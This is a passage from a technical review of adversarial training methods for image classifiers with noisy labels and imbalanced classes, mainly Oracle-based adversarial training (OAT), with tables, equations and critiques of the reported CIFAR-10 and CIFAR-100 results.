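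They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at noise rates of 0.2 and 0.4. The table gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, at the last checkpoint.

| Method | Symmetric, 0.2 | Symmetric, 0.4 | Asymmetric, 0.2 | Asymmetric, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 76.88 / 29.18 | 69.21 / 26.67 | 80.61 / 38.99 | 73.66 / 35.68 |
| TRADES | 74.76 / 37.99 | 60.23 / 24.47 | 77.71 / 48.10 | 70.87 / 38.91 |
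| TRADES with the new first term | 83.89 / 49.35 | 77.91 / 44.09 | 84.52 / 45.76 | 72.74 / 38.53 |
| NRAT | 82.72 / 48.70 | 75.87 / 47.15 | 83.36 / 48.55 | 71.01 / 37.42 |

With 40% symmetric noise, NRAT nearly doubles the AutoAttack accuracy of TRADES, and most of the gain comes from the new first term. With 40% asymmetric noise, NRAT is slightly less robust than TRADES. The theory for asymmetric noise requires a classifier with zero loss on the correct labels, and Chen and colleagues point out that adversarial training is far from achieving that loss.

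NRAT's gains are smaller at the best checkpoints. With 40% symmetric noise, it reaches 49.00% under AutoAttack, compared with 45.68% for TRADES. These figures are hard to trust, however, because NRAT's best checkpoint reaches 46.32% with correct labels but 55.38% when 20% of them are wrong. With adversarial weight perturbation added, it reaches 57.80% with 20% symmetric noise and 60.68% with 40%. More label errors should not make a network more robust, and Chen and colleagues do not explain the increase.

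### Outlier-robust adversarial training

*Outlier Robust Adversarial Training* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduces ORAT, which attacks all $n$ training images, ranks them from highest loss to lowest, and trains only on those ranked from $m+1$ to $k$. It drops the $m$ images with the highest losses because their labels are often wrong. It also drops the $n-k$ images with the lowest losses, which the network already classifies easily, so that harder examples and minority groups count for more.

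For ten images with losses of 4.1, 3.0, 2.2, 1.9, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, setting $m=2$ and $k=8$ leaves the six from 2.2 to 0.6. Sorting the whole dataset after every weight update would be slow, so ORAT learns two thresholds instead. The loss $\ell$ on an image becomes

$$\min\big(\hat\lambda,\;\max(0,\ell-\lambda)\big),$$

which is flat for images with a loss below $\lambda$ or above $\lambda+\hat\lambda$. Those images no longer affect the weights.

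Hu and colleagues proved that this loss can be consistent under attack for two classes, a property that ordinary cross-entropy lacks. Their theorem assumes that some classifier makes no errors under attack on the data distribution. No such classifier exists if the distribution includes wrong labels, so the guarantee does not cover the noisy data they designed ORAT for.

The experiments covered noise rates from 0.1 to 0.4, with a small network on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy in percent at a symmetric noise rate of 0.2 and a radius of 8/255. It includes the label-correction method by Zhu and colleagues, which relabels images with a high loss and a low attack step count.

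| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 23.06 | 9.89 |
| Label correction by Zhu and colleagues | 22.29 | 9.78 |
| ORAT | 23.35 | 12.22 |

The gain on CIFAR-10 is negligible, and clean accuracy there is 2.6 points lower than with PGD-AT. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rises from 26.77% to 32.83%. Discarding the high-loss images once, before adversarial training begins, works less well than ORAT.

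Symmetric noise did far more damage in the ORAT experiments than elsewhere. With 10% noise, the clean accuracy of ordinary training on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.63% to 61.80%. Huang and colleagues got 85.57% with 20% noise, using ordinary training with early stopping, though their network was larger. So it is unclear how much ORAT would help in a more typical setup. Hu and colleagues also chose $m$ and $k$ by grid search, while someone with only noisy data would have to estimate how many images to drop.

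*Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) reweights the training examples instead of using a fixed cut-off, so that the network gradually forgets those with wrong labels. The method, ANTIDOTE, addresses wrong labels rather than attacks on images, despite the word "adversarial" in its full name.

### Rare classes can lose their correct labels

Self-correction can also replace correct labels with wrong ones. Suppose trucks are a rare class, and a biased network gives a correctly labelled truck a 50% probability of being an automobile and 30% of being a truck. Under self-adaptive training, "automobile" overtakes "truck" after 18 updates. The truck class then loses one of its few examples, which makes the network even more biased.

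Results on long-tailed CIFAR-10 with correct labels fit this account. In Li and colleagues' experiments at an imbalance ratio of 0.1, clean accuracy under self-adaptive training falls from 66.32% at the best checkpoint to 51.06% at the last, while under PGD-AT it rises from 72.27% to 73.91%. Under temporal ensembling, which never changes the given labels, it stays at about 67%. Li and colleagues did not report how many labels self-adaptive training changed in each class.

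Dropping images with high losses carries a similar risk. The long-tailed training set at this ratio has 20,431 images. If 20% of the labels were wrong and ORAT dropped that share, it would ignore about 4,100 images, more than all the frogs, horses, ships and trucks combined. These could include correctly labelled images from those four classes, which also tend to have high losses.

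## Correcting labels with a separately trained oracle

In self-correction, the network that learns to resist attacks also corrects the labels. OAT corrects them with a separate network, the oracle, which trains only on unmodified images. Li and colleagues argue that this makes wrong labels easier to find. In ordinary training, mislabelled images tend to have higher losses and less confident predictions than correctly labelled ones. In adversarial training, losses are high and confidence is low for all images, so neither helps much in finding wrong labels.

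The oracle and the robust model are both ResNet-18 networks. In each of OAT's 200 epochs, the oracle first trains for a round and then predicts a label for every training image. The robust model then trains on attacked images, using these predictions in place of the given labels.

Most of the label correction comes from SSR (Sample Selection and Relabelling), a method for ordinary training by Feng, Tzimiropoulos and Patras (2021). They designed it for data with an unknown noise rate and noise type.

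In long-tailed CIFAR-10 at an imbalance ratio of 0.02, 5,000 images are labeled "airplane", 3,237 "automobile" and 100 "truck". Most of these labels are right, but some are wrong, such as "automobile" on a photograph of a truck.

### Oversampling to equal label counts

Before the first epoch, OAT copies images until every label has as many examples as the most common one, here 5,000. It keeps all 100 images labelled "truck" and adds 4,900 copies drawn from them at random with replacement, so each image appears about 50 times. The label "automobile" has 3,237 images and needs only 1,763 copies, so the mislabelled truck has a 42% chance of appearing more than once.

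The enlarged set has 50,000 entries but only 13,996 different images. OAT draws the copies once and keeps them throughout training. Because the true classes are unknown at this point, OAT equalises the number of entries per given label, and the true class counts may remain uneven.

### Replacing labels at 80% confidence

At the start of each epoch, the oracle predicts class probabilities for every image in the enlarged set. If $A(x)$ is the given label of image $x$ and $o_i(x)$ is the oracle's probability for class $i$, the new label is

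$$A_r(x)=\begin{cases}\arg\max_i o_i(x) & \text{if } \max_i o_i(x)\ge 0.8,\\ A(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the oracle gives the photograph a 55% probability of showing a truck, the label stays "automobile". Once the probability reaches 80%, the label changes to "truck" immediately. Self-adaptive training, by comparison, needed 11 updates to change a label when the predicted probabilities of the two classes differed by 0.5.

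The rule starts again from the given label in every epoch. If the oracle's confidence later drops below 0.8, the photograph's label goes back to "automobile", so the rule can undo an early mistake. But a confident wrong prediction can replace a correct label.

The oracle's confidence can reach 80% even when most labels are wrong, because its classifier trains only on a trusted part of the data, where most labels are right. At a symmetric noise rate of 0.6, only 40% of all trucks have the label "truck". If the classifier instead learned these label frequencies accurately, it would give a typical truck about a 40% probability of being a truck.

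SSR can correct labels accurately even when most of them are wrong. In one CIFAR-10 test, Feng and colleagues replaced 90% of the labels at random, which left 19% correct because some replacements were right by chance. More than 95% of the labels SSR changed ended up correct. Accuracy at this noise rate dropped severely when they trained on all images instead of a trusted subset.

They used a threshold of 0.9 for light noise and 0.8 for heavy symmetric noise, so choosing the threshold requires some knowledge of the noise rate. OAT uses 0.8 in all its experiments.

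### The vote of 200 neighbours

OAT chooses the trusted examples by comparing each image's label with those of similar images. The oracle's feature encoder, the part of the network before the final classifier, turns every image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. For each image, OAT finds the 200 entries in the enlarged set with the most similar vectors and takes the most common label among them, after any replacements. It marks the image as trusted if that label matches the image's own, and as suspect otherwise.

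The mislabelled truck might go through these stages, with invented probabilities:

| Oracle's probability for "truck" | Current label | Most common label among neighbours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Automobile | Automobile | Trusted with the wrong label |
| 55% | Automobile | Truck | Suspect |
| 83% | Truck | Truck | Trusted with the right label |

The oracle's confidence alone is not enough for an image to be trusted. If the oracle changed a photograph's label to "truck" while most of the photograph's neighbours were still labelled "automobile", the photograph would be suspect under its new label.

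Using many neighbours matters when most labels are wrong. Suppose all 200 neighbours are trucks and the symmetric noise rate is 0.8. On average, 40 of them are labelled "truck" and about 18 have each of the other labels, so "truck" nearly always wins the vote. With ten neighbours, the expected counts would be 2 and 0.9, and another label would often beat "truck" by chance. More neighbours do not help if most trucks have the same wrong label. At an asymmetric noise rate of 0.6, about 120 of the 200 trucks are labelled "automobile", so "automobile" wins.

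### Why not use the loss?

The more common way to find wrong labels is to look for high losses, which risks rejecting correct labels in rare classes. To reduce that risk, *Learning with Imbalanced Noisy Data by Preventing Bias in Sample Selection* (2024) proposes normalising the losses and selecting images within each class.

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) found the same problem in tissue images, using a version of PathMNIST with an imbalance ratio of 0.01. Relabelling helped because it let the network use images that selection alone would have discarded. OAT also relabels, so a suspect image can return to the classifier's training data.

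Selecting samples by loss is also difficult in practice, because the network needs some training before its losses are informative. Feng and colleagues note that 50 epochs of this warm-up can cause overfitting on CIFAR-10 with heavy noise, while 5 may be too few on CIFAR-100 with mild noise. Neighbour votes need no warm-up, since even an encoder with random weights places many similar images close together.

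They compared the two approaches in ordinary training, with relabelling switched off. The table gives final test accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise.

| Information about the noise | Selection by the classifier's predictions | Selection by neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Number of wrong labels unknown | 48.88 | 88.20 |
| Number of wrong labels known | 84.33 | 75.47 |

The neighbour vote is far better in the first row, which is closer to practice. Feng and colleagues write that it is better whether or not the number of wrong labels is known, but the second row contradicts this claim.

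Imbalance also affects selection by neighbours. *Understanding and Mitigating the Bias in Sample Selection* (2024) measured selection quality for each class and found it worse in tail classes. Training on the selected images then increased the imbalance. When selection discards correctly labelled images from a class, the model improves little on that class, so the next round of selection is again poor for it. The oracle works in such rounds and has the same risk.

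### Training the oracle

The oracle's classifier trains on the trusted examples and their current labels with ordinary cross-entropy. While the truck is suspect, this loss does not train the classifier to label it either "automobile" or "truck".

Every image, trusted or suspect, still helps train the feature encoder through a contrastive loss. In general, a contrastive loss trains a network to give similar features to different versions of the same image. OAT makes two versions of each image. One has only random cropping and flipping, and the other also has stronger changes from AutoAugment. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are these versions and $F$ is the encoder, the loss is

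$$L_{\text{COS}}=-\cos\big(H(F(x_1)),\,P(H(F(x_2)))\big).$$

$H$ and $P$ are small networks with one hidden layer each, and the cosine is 1 when the two outputs point in the same direction. The formula contains no labels, so the truck's wrong label cannot distort this part of the training. Giving every image the same features would also minimise this loss, but the classification loss discourages that because reducing it requires different features for different classes.

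The design follows BYOL, an earlier method that uses a second, slowly updated encoder. Li and colleagues leave that encoder out to save time, citing earlier evidence that one shared encoder can give good results.

OAT's ablation does not test the contrastive loss, but Feng and colleagues report SSR's accuracy with and without a similar loss. The loss raised accuracy from 61.8% to 66.6% on CIFAR-100 with 90% symmetric noise, but only from 96.3% to 96.7% on CIFAR-10 with 20% noise. It seems most useful when there are many classes and few correct labels.

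### What the robust model takes from the oracle

After its training round, the oracle predicts a class for every image in the original dataset, without the extra copies. The robust model uses these predictions in the attack, the logit adjustment and the training targets.

OAT runs the PGD attack with the oracle's most likely class as the label. This prediction always replaces the given label, even when the oracle's confidence is below the 80% threshold. At 55% confidence, the photograph is therefore still labelled "automobile" in the oracle's own training set, but the attack on the robust model treats it as a truck. OAT also replaces the labels of correctly labelled images, so it loses a correct label whenever the oracle misclassifies one of them.

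The oracle's predictions also provide the class sizes for logit adjustment. If $N_i$ is the number of images that the oracle assigns to class $i$, OAT adds $\log N_i$ to the robust model's logit for that class, both in the attack and in the weight update. For the training targets, OAT keeps the oracle's full list of probabilities. The loss on an attacked image $x'$ is

$$L_{\text{CE}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{C}o_i(x)\,\log\frac{e^{f_i(x')+\log N_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{f_j(x')+\log N_j}},$$

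where $f_i$ is the robust model's logit for class $i$ and $o_i(x)$ is the oracle's probability for the unmodified image.

Suppose the oracle gives the photograph an 83% probability of being a truck and a 12% probability of being an automobile, and assigns 100 images to trucks and 3,237 to automobiles. Without the adjustment, the loss is lowest when the truck logit exceeds the automobile logit by $\log(83/12)$, or 1.9. The adjustment adds $\log(3237/100)$, about 3.5, so the loss is lowest at a gap of 5.4.

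Soft targets are also meant to reduce robust overfitting, like the softened labels in temporal ensembling. For the same reason, Li and colleagues never lower the oracle's learning rate, though they cut the robust model's rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. They observed that a high rate slows the oracle's convergence and leaves some uncertainty in its predictions, which improves the robust model's robustness.

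Combining these soft targets with logit adjustment may correct for class size twice, as combining balanced softmax with class-balanced sampling does. The oracle learns from data in which all labels are equally common, so its probabilities for ambiguous images already favour rare classes. In the earlier two-class example, training on equal label counts would raise the predicted probability that an image shows a truck from 30% to 79%. If the robust model then learned this target with the adjusted loss and the true class sizes, it would predict 97%.

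The effect is small for images the oracle is almost certain about, since 99% and 99.9% confidence lead to the same decision. It should matter most for ambiguous images, which could make up a noticeable share of a class with 100 examples.

### Linking the two networks

Two more terms connect the networks, and Li and colleagues call them the oracle-model interaction. The first belongs to the oracle's loss and rewards it for making predictions that differ from the robust model's:

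$$L_{\text{MSE}}=-\mathrm{MSE}\big(o(x),\,m(x)\big).$$

Here $m(x)$ is the robust model's list of probabilities for the unmodified image, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the two lists. The term applies only to trusted examples. It is meant to give the robust model information that its own predictions do not contain. If the two networks always agreed, the oracle's soft targets would only repeat what the robust model had already learned.

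The term that rewards disagreement is too weak to do much harm to the oracle's ability to find correct labels. If the squared difference is averaged over ten classes, as is usual, it can never exceed 0.2, whereas cross-entropy rises by 0.69 when the probability of the current label falls from 100% to 50%. For a trusted image, the sum of the two terms is still lowest when the oracle gives the current label a probability of 100%, whatever the robust model predicts. For example, if the robust model gives the correct label "truck" 60%, the easiest way for the oracle to differ is to give "truck" a higher probability.

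The second interaction term belongs to the robust model's loss. It brings the model's features for an attacked image closer to the oracle's features for the original:

$$-\cos\big(H(F(x)),\,P(H(G(x')))\big),$$

where $G$ is the robust model's encoder. This is the contrastive loss again, with the attack as a strong form of augmentation. It gives the robust model information about which images resemble each other, including information that a single label or a list of ten probabilities leaves out.

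The complete losses are simple sums:

$$L_{\text{oracle}}=L_{\text{COS}}+L_{\text{CE}}+L_{\text{MSE}},\qquad L_{\text{robust}}=L_{\text{CE}}+L_{\text{COS}}.$$

Each network has its own version of $L_{\text{CE}}$ and $L_{\text{COS}}$. The terms have no weights to tune, which is convenient when there is no clean data to tune on.

### What the ablation shows

Li and colleagues tested some of these parts on CIFAR-10 with correct labels. Each row adds one part to the previous row with the same imbalance ratio. Accuracies are in percent.

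| Ratio | Version | Clean, best | AutoAttack, best | Clean, last | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oracle and robust model | 82.73 | 48.74 | 85.01 | 46.11 |
| 1 | + interaction terms | 83.15 | 48.80 | 85.10 | 47.44 |
| 1 | + logit adjustment | 83.49 | 48.49 | 85.44 | 47.25 |
| 0.02 | With interaction terms | 63.10 | 29.96 | 63.95 | 27.68 |
| 0.02 | + logit adjustment | 74.46 | 31.33 | 68.70 | 24.63 |

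On balanced data, the oracle mainly helps by reducing robust overfitting. Plain PGD-AT's AutoAttack accuracy drops 5.9 points between its best and last checkpoints. With an oracle the drop is 2.6 points, and with the interaction terms it is 1.4. There are no wrong labels to correct here, so the improvement probably comes from the soft targets. At the best checkpoint, the interaction terms add only 0.06 points of AutoAttack accuracy.

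The paper reports that logit adjustment harms both clean accuracy and robustness on balanced data, but its table shows clean accuracy rising from 83.15% to 83.49% and AutoAttack accuracy falling from 48.80% to 48.49%. Neither change means much, because the adjustment adds nearly the same number to every logit when class sizes are equal. Both changes are also smaller than the standard deviation of 0.45 points that Yue and colleagues found between repeated runs of a similar method.

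At a ratio of 0.02, logit adjustment raises clean accuracy at the best checkpoint by 11.4 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 1.4. This pattern is familiar from long-tailed adversarial training. At the last checkpoint, the adjusted model is 3 points less robust than the one without adjustment, so the reported gain depends on early stopping.

The OAT paper attributes the extra overfitting to errors in the oracle's class counts. Those errors may contribute, but the labels in this experiment are correct, so it could be repeated with the true counts to measure their effect. AT-BSL, which uses the true counts, lost 4.8 points of AutoAttack accuracy between its best and last checkpoints in Yue and colleagues' experiments at this imbalance ratio. OAT loses 6.7 points, so most of its decline could occur even with perfect counts.

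Comparing OAT with AT-BSL also shows roughly what the oracle adds when labels are correct. OAT's best AutoAttack accuracy is 31.33%, slightly lower than AT-BSL's 31.78%, but its clean accuracy is more than 5 points higher. The two papers used different training settings, so small differences between their results are not informative.

All five rows use correct labels, although the oracle's main purpose is to replace wrong ones. No row removes the oversampling, the 80% threshold, the neighbour vote or the oracle's contrastive loss. The best evidence for these parts comes from SSR, in ordinary training and mostly on balanced data.

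### The cost of a second network

On one RTX 3090 graphics card, an epoch on CIFAR-10 takes 110 seconds with PGD-AT and 155 seconds with OAT. Of those 155 seconds, the robust model takes 116 and the oracle takes 39, since the oracle is trained without attacks. Over 200 epochs, OAT takes about 8.6 hours instead of 6.1, or 41% longer. It also keeps two networks in memory during training, but only the robust model is needed afterwards.

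These times presumably refer to the full dataset of 50,000 images. At an imbalance ratio of 0.02, OAT would take longer relative to PGD-AT, because the robust model trains on 13,996 images while the oracle still goes through 50,000 entries. If training time is proportional to the number of images, PGD-AT would take about 31 seconds per epoch and OAT about 71.

### How accurate are the corrected labels?

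Li and colleagues plot the oracle's predicted class counts at epochs 10, 50 and 100 beside the true counts and the counts of the given labels. The predicted counts come close to the true ones, even when both the given labels and the true classes are long-tailed. They do not report the share of training labels that are correct after the oracle's correction.

Logit adjustment needs accurate class counts, but the counts can be accurate even when individual labels are wrong. If the oracle labeled 50 trucks as automobiles and 50 automobiles as trucks, the counts would be correct but 100 labels would be wrong. Each wrong label would misdirect an attack and supply a bad training target. In a class of 100 images, 50 such errors would affect half the class, and the plot would not show them.

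Indirect evidence suggests that the oracle's labels are mostly correct on balanced data. OAT's clean accuracy on balanced CIFAR-10 drops by little more than a point as the symmetric noise rate rises from 0 to 0.8, which would be hard to explain if many labels remained wrong. SSR's measured relabelling accuracy also supports this. Feng and colleagues also measured how well SSR separated correct labels from wrong ones. Its F-score, which is 1 only if the trusted set contains every correct label and no wrong ones, was above 0.95 in most cases. These results don't show how accurate the oracle is on rare classes. Li and colleagues could have reported accuracy for each class, because they added the noise themselves and so had the true labels.

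### Copies that vote for themselves

Oversampling before the vote creates a problem for images with a wrong *rare* label. Suppose an automobile has the label "truck", the rarest label at a ratio of 0.02. Oversampling gives it about 50 entries in the enlarged set. These copies have identical features, so they are each other's nearest neighbours and supply about a quarter of the 200 votes, all for "truck". Random cropping would hardly separate them, because the contrastive loss trains the encoder to ignore such changes.

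SSR, the method that OAT adapts, avoids much of this by voting on the original images. It corrects for class size by dividing each label's votes by the number of images with that label. It chooses the trusted images first and only then oversamples the rare classes among them.

The table shows roughly how much the order matters by giving the expected votes on the mislabelled automobile's label. The calculation assumes symmetric noise that makes the same share of labels wrong under every label, as in Li and colleagues' datasets. It also assumes that the features are good enough for all the neighbours to be automobiles, and that the oracle has not yet replaced any labels. In SSR, one vote for "truck" counts as much as 32 votes for "automobile", because "automobile" has 32 times as many images as "truck".

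| Noise rate | OAT, "automobile" | OAT, "truck" | SSR, "automobile" | SSR, "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 90 | 57 | 160 | 44 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 60 | 128 | 54 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 63 | 80 | 68 |

At a noise rate of 0.6, OAT's vote is a tie, so about half of such images would pass as correctly labelled trucks, and at 0.8 most would. SSR's average result is right at all three rates, but at 0.8 one more neighbour labelled "truck" would reverse it. Both methods give an image with a rare label the same extra weight relative to one with a common label, but SSR uses 200 separate images, while copies take up many of the places in OAT's vote.

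Once a mislabelled image passes, the oracle's classifier trains on all 50 copies of it in every epoch. This makes the oracle more likely to memorise the wrong label and supply it to the robust model.

The problem should be worst early in training. As the oracle becomes confident about other automobiles, it replaces their wrong labels, and the votes for "automobile" can rise towards 150 of the 200 and outnumber the 50 copies. Whether this happens in time depends on how quickly the oracle learns the common classes relative to how quickly it memorises the copies. The number of copies depends on how uneven the given labels are. If the true classes had a ratio of 0.02 and 40% symmetric noise were then added, the labels would have a ratio of about 0.2, and an image with the rarest label would have about 5 copies.

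Copying also gives each correctly labelled truck about 50 votes for its own label, which helps keep rare images in the trusted set. But where images labelled "truck" fill a neighbourhood, its 200 entries may come from only four photographs. Feng and colleagues found that the number of neighbours mattered little for SSR unless it was extremely small, and OAT may in effect be using such a small number for the rarest label.

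OAT oversamples before the vote, so if the vote rejects more images with rare labels than with common ones, the trusted set becomes uneven again and no later step rebalances it. SSR rebalances after selection. Its two corrections for class size raised accuracy by only 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise and 0.7 points on Clothing1M, but neither dataset is as uneven as CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 0.02.

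Li and colleagues say they use the same nearest-neighbour structure as SSR, which may include its division by label counts. This division initially changes nothing on a set where the counts are already equal. They describe no step that removes duplicates before the vote. Voting on the original images and oversampling afterwards, as SSR does, would address both problems with almost no extra work.

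## Results with noisy labels and uneven classes together

Li and colleagues tested OAT on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with wrong labels, uneven class sizes or both. They compared it with PGD-AT, TRADES, self-adaptive training, temporal ensembling and RoBal, using ResNet-18 for every method. The table covers some of the settings with symmetric noise. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, in percent at the best checkpoint. The imbalance ratio is calculated from the given labels.

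| Dataset | Label ratio | Noise rate | PGD-AT | RoBal | OAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0 | 82.92 / 47.83 | 81.73 / 46.92 | 83.49 / 48.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.6 | 66.97 / 40.70 | 51.88 / 36.17 | 83.00 / 48.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.8 | no convergence | no convergence | 82.24 / 48.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 0 | 72.27 / 35.31 | 75.93 / 38.54 | 79.42 / 41.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 48.97 / 28.87 | 55.13 / 37.00 | 80.07 / 42.86 |
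| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 31.42 / 20.97 | 32.14 / 25.20 | 80.72 / 42.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.6 | no convergence | 28.06 / 22.01 | 73.54 / 35.60 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 0.6 | 33.83 / 17.86 | 34.79 / 17.39 | 56.95 / 25.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 0 | 42.59 / 14.85 | 43.43 / 16.94 | 50.10 / 19.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 19.98 / 9.38 | 16.59 / 8.52 | 48.50 / 18.83 |

With a label ratio of 0.1 and a noise rate of 0.6 on CIFAR-10, OAT beats RoBal by 48.6 points of clean accuracy and 17.6 points of AutoAttack accuracy. The abstract claims gains of more than 20 and 10 points when both problems occur together. On CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, OAT achieves both gains at a noise rate of 0.6. Its lead over RoBal under AutoAttack is 6 to 7 points at 0.4 and about 4 at 0.2. On CIFAR-100, its lead over the most robust competitor stays below 10 points in every combined setting.

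### Label correction on balanced data

Balanced data give the clearest test of label correction, because only the labels change. As the noise rate rises from 0 to 0.8, OAT loses 1.3 points of clean accuracy and 0.4 points of AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 5.3 and 1.1 points respectively on CIFAR-100. It is the only method in the comparison that converges at a noise rate of 0.8.

Temporal ensembling is more robust than OAT when few or no labels are wrong. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 50.37% with correct labels and 49.12% at a noise rate of 0.2, compared with 48.49% and 48.13% for OAT. At a noise rate of 0.4, OAT is more robust, with 48.58% against 46.80%.

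OAT keeps most of its robust accuracy under attacks stronger than PGD-20, so its robustness does not depend on a weakness of PGD. On balanced CIFAR-10 with correct labels, its accuracy is 52.73% under PGD-20 and 52.33% under a 100-step version. It drops to 50.36% when the 100-step attack maximises the gap between the highest wrong logit and the correct one instead of the cross-entropy, and to 48.49% under AutoAttack. The pattern is similar in the noisy and long-tailed settings.

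### Why more noise can mean higher accuracy

At a label ratio of 0.1, OAT is more accurate with 60% label noise than with correct labels. Clean accuracy rises from 79.42% to 80.72% and AutoAttack accuracy from 41.69% to 42.84%. Label correction can't explain this improvement, because even perfect correction would only restore the correct labels.

The explanation is how Li and colleagues built the datasets. They started with balanced CIFAR-10, added label noise, and only then removed images to create the long tail, using the noisy labels to decide how many images to keep in each class. An image of a truck labelled "airplane" was therefore as likely to be kept as a real airplane with that label.

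With 60% noise, 2,000 of the 5,000 images labelled "airplane" show airplanes, and about 333 show each of the other nine classes. The same proportions hold for every label. At a ratio of 0.1, the recipe keeps all 5,000 images labelled "airplane" but only 500 labelled "truck". The true number of airplanes is then

$$0.4\times 5{,}000+\frac{0.6}{9}\times(20{,}431-5{,}000)\approx 3{,}030,$$

where 20,431 is the total number of images. The true number of trucks is

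$$0.4\times 500+\frac{0.6}{9}\times(20{,}431-500)\approx 1{,}530.$$

The true imbalance ratio is therefore about 0.5. Increasing the label noise from zero to 60% raises the number of trucks in the training set from 500 to 1,500, while the total number of images stays the same.

The next table repeats the calculation for all noise rates, assuming the classes are in CIFAR-10's usual order. The last two columns give OAT's results at the best checkpoint.

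| Label ratio | Noise rate | True airplanes | True trucks | True ratio | Trucks labelled "truck" | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 5,000 | 500 | 0.10 | 500 | 79.42 | 41.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 4,340 | 840 | 0.19 | 400 | 79.57 | 42.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 3,690 | 1,190 | 0.32 | 300 | 80.07 | 42.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 3,030 | 1,530 | 0.50 | 200 | 80.72 | 42.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 2,370 | 1,870 | 0.79 | 100 | 78.18 | 42.26 |
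| 0.02 | 0 | 5,000 | 100 | 0.02 | 100 | 74.46 | 31.33 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 4,200 | 390 | 0.09 | 80 | 74.03 | 36.09 |
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 3,400 | 680 | 0.20 | 60 | 76.13 | 37.48 |
| 0.02 | 0.6 | 2,600 | 970 | 0.37 | 40 | 73.54 | 35.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 1,800 | 1,260 | 0.70 | 20 | 54.68 | 26.56 |

The effect is clearest at a label ratio of 0.02, where AutoAttack accuracy rises by more than 6 points as the noise rate goes from 0 to 0.4 and the number of trucks from 100 to about 680. It falls at higher noise rates, presumably because the oracle has too few correct labels to learn from. At a ratio of 0.1, the rise is only about a point, which could partly be chance.

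Li and colleagues describe this construction openly and define separate imbalance ratios for the noisy and the true labels. They note that the noisy labels can be badly imbalanced even when the true classes are balanced, and say that this makes adversarial training harder. This holds for methods that use the noisy labels as given, but for a method that corrects them, the noise supplies extra images of the rare classes. In their introduction, they describe the dataset with a ratio of 0.1 and 60% noise as heavily imbalanced, but its largest class is actually only twice the size of its smallest.

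The results lack a comparison between OAT and training on the same 20,431 images with their correct labels. This comparison would show how much the remaining label errors reduce accuracy.

### Why the other methods collapse

The construction of these datasets also explains why PGD-AT does so badly on them. The overall noise rate is 60%, but at a ratio of 0.1 about 34% of airplanes and 87% of trucks have a wrong label. Of the 1,530 trucks, 333 are labelled "airplane" and only 200 "truck", so a network that accurately learned the given labels would classify a typical truck as an airplane, and would do the same with a typical ship.

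Logit adjustment by the given label counts should, in theory, fix this. Trucks make up 40% of the images labelled "truck" but under 7% of those labelled "airplane". Dividing the predicted probabilities by the label counts therefore makes "truck" the best choice for an image of a truck, and likewise for every other class. The adjustment in effect restores the balanced noisy dataset from which the images came. The earlier three-class example, in which combining noisy probabilities with noisy priors gave the wrong answer, does not apply here because every label has the same share of errors.

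For these datasets, the noisy label counts are the right ones for RoBal's logit adjustment when training on the given labels, so its low accuracy must have other causes. Li and colleagues instead argue that RoBal needs correct labels because noisy counts make the adjustment wrong. But even on balanced data with 60% noise, where the adjustment has no effect, RoBal's clean accuracy is 15 points below PGD-AT's. Other parts of RoBal, such as the cosine classifier, may work poorly with noisy labels.

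RoBal may also have needed more training, since it ran for 80 epochs and the other methods ran for 200. At a ratio of 0.1 and 60% noise, its best and last results are identical, so its robustness may still have been improving when training stopped.

AT-BSL would have been a more informative baseline, since it applies logit adjustment without most of RoBal's other parts. It came out after OAT, but balanced softmax already existed. We don't know whether AT-BSL with the given label counts would come close to OAT at 60% noise. PGD-AT reaches 66.97% clean accuracy on balanced data at that noise rate, which suggests that AT-BSL might do much better than RoBal's 32.14%, although it would have fewer images to learn from than PGD-AT had.

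### Making the true classes uneven first

Karthik and colleagues use the opposite order, which creates a different problem. They first cut CIFAR-10 to a ratio of 0.01, which leaves 50 images in the smallest class, and then add the noise. At a noise rate of 0.9, only 5 of those 50 images keep their original label.

At a ratio of 0.1 and 60% noise, the two orders compare as follows.

| | Noise first, as in OAT's tests | Long tail first |
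|---|---|---|
| True airplanes | 3,030 | 5,000 |
| True trucks | 1,530 | 500 |
| Images labelled "airplane" | 5,000 | 3,030 |
| Images labelled "truck" | 500 | 1,530 |
| Trucks labelled "truck" | 200 | 200 |

Reversing the order of the two steps swaps the true class sizes and the label counts. If the long tail is created before the noise is added, the labels look fairly balanced even though trucks are rare. Correcting every label would then return OAT to the correct-label setting, where it reached 79.42% clean accuracy and 41.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. More noise should therefore not improve its results, except by chance.

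OAT's first step, oversampling to equal label counts, also works much better when the noise comes before the imbalance. OAT then copies the 500 images labelled "truck" until there are 5,000 entries, about 2,000 of which show trucks. Each of the other nine labels contributes about 333 more entries that show trucks, which brings the total to 5,000. Every true class ends up with the same number of entries, so oversampling undoes the imbalance, except that copies replace the deleted photographs.

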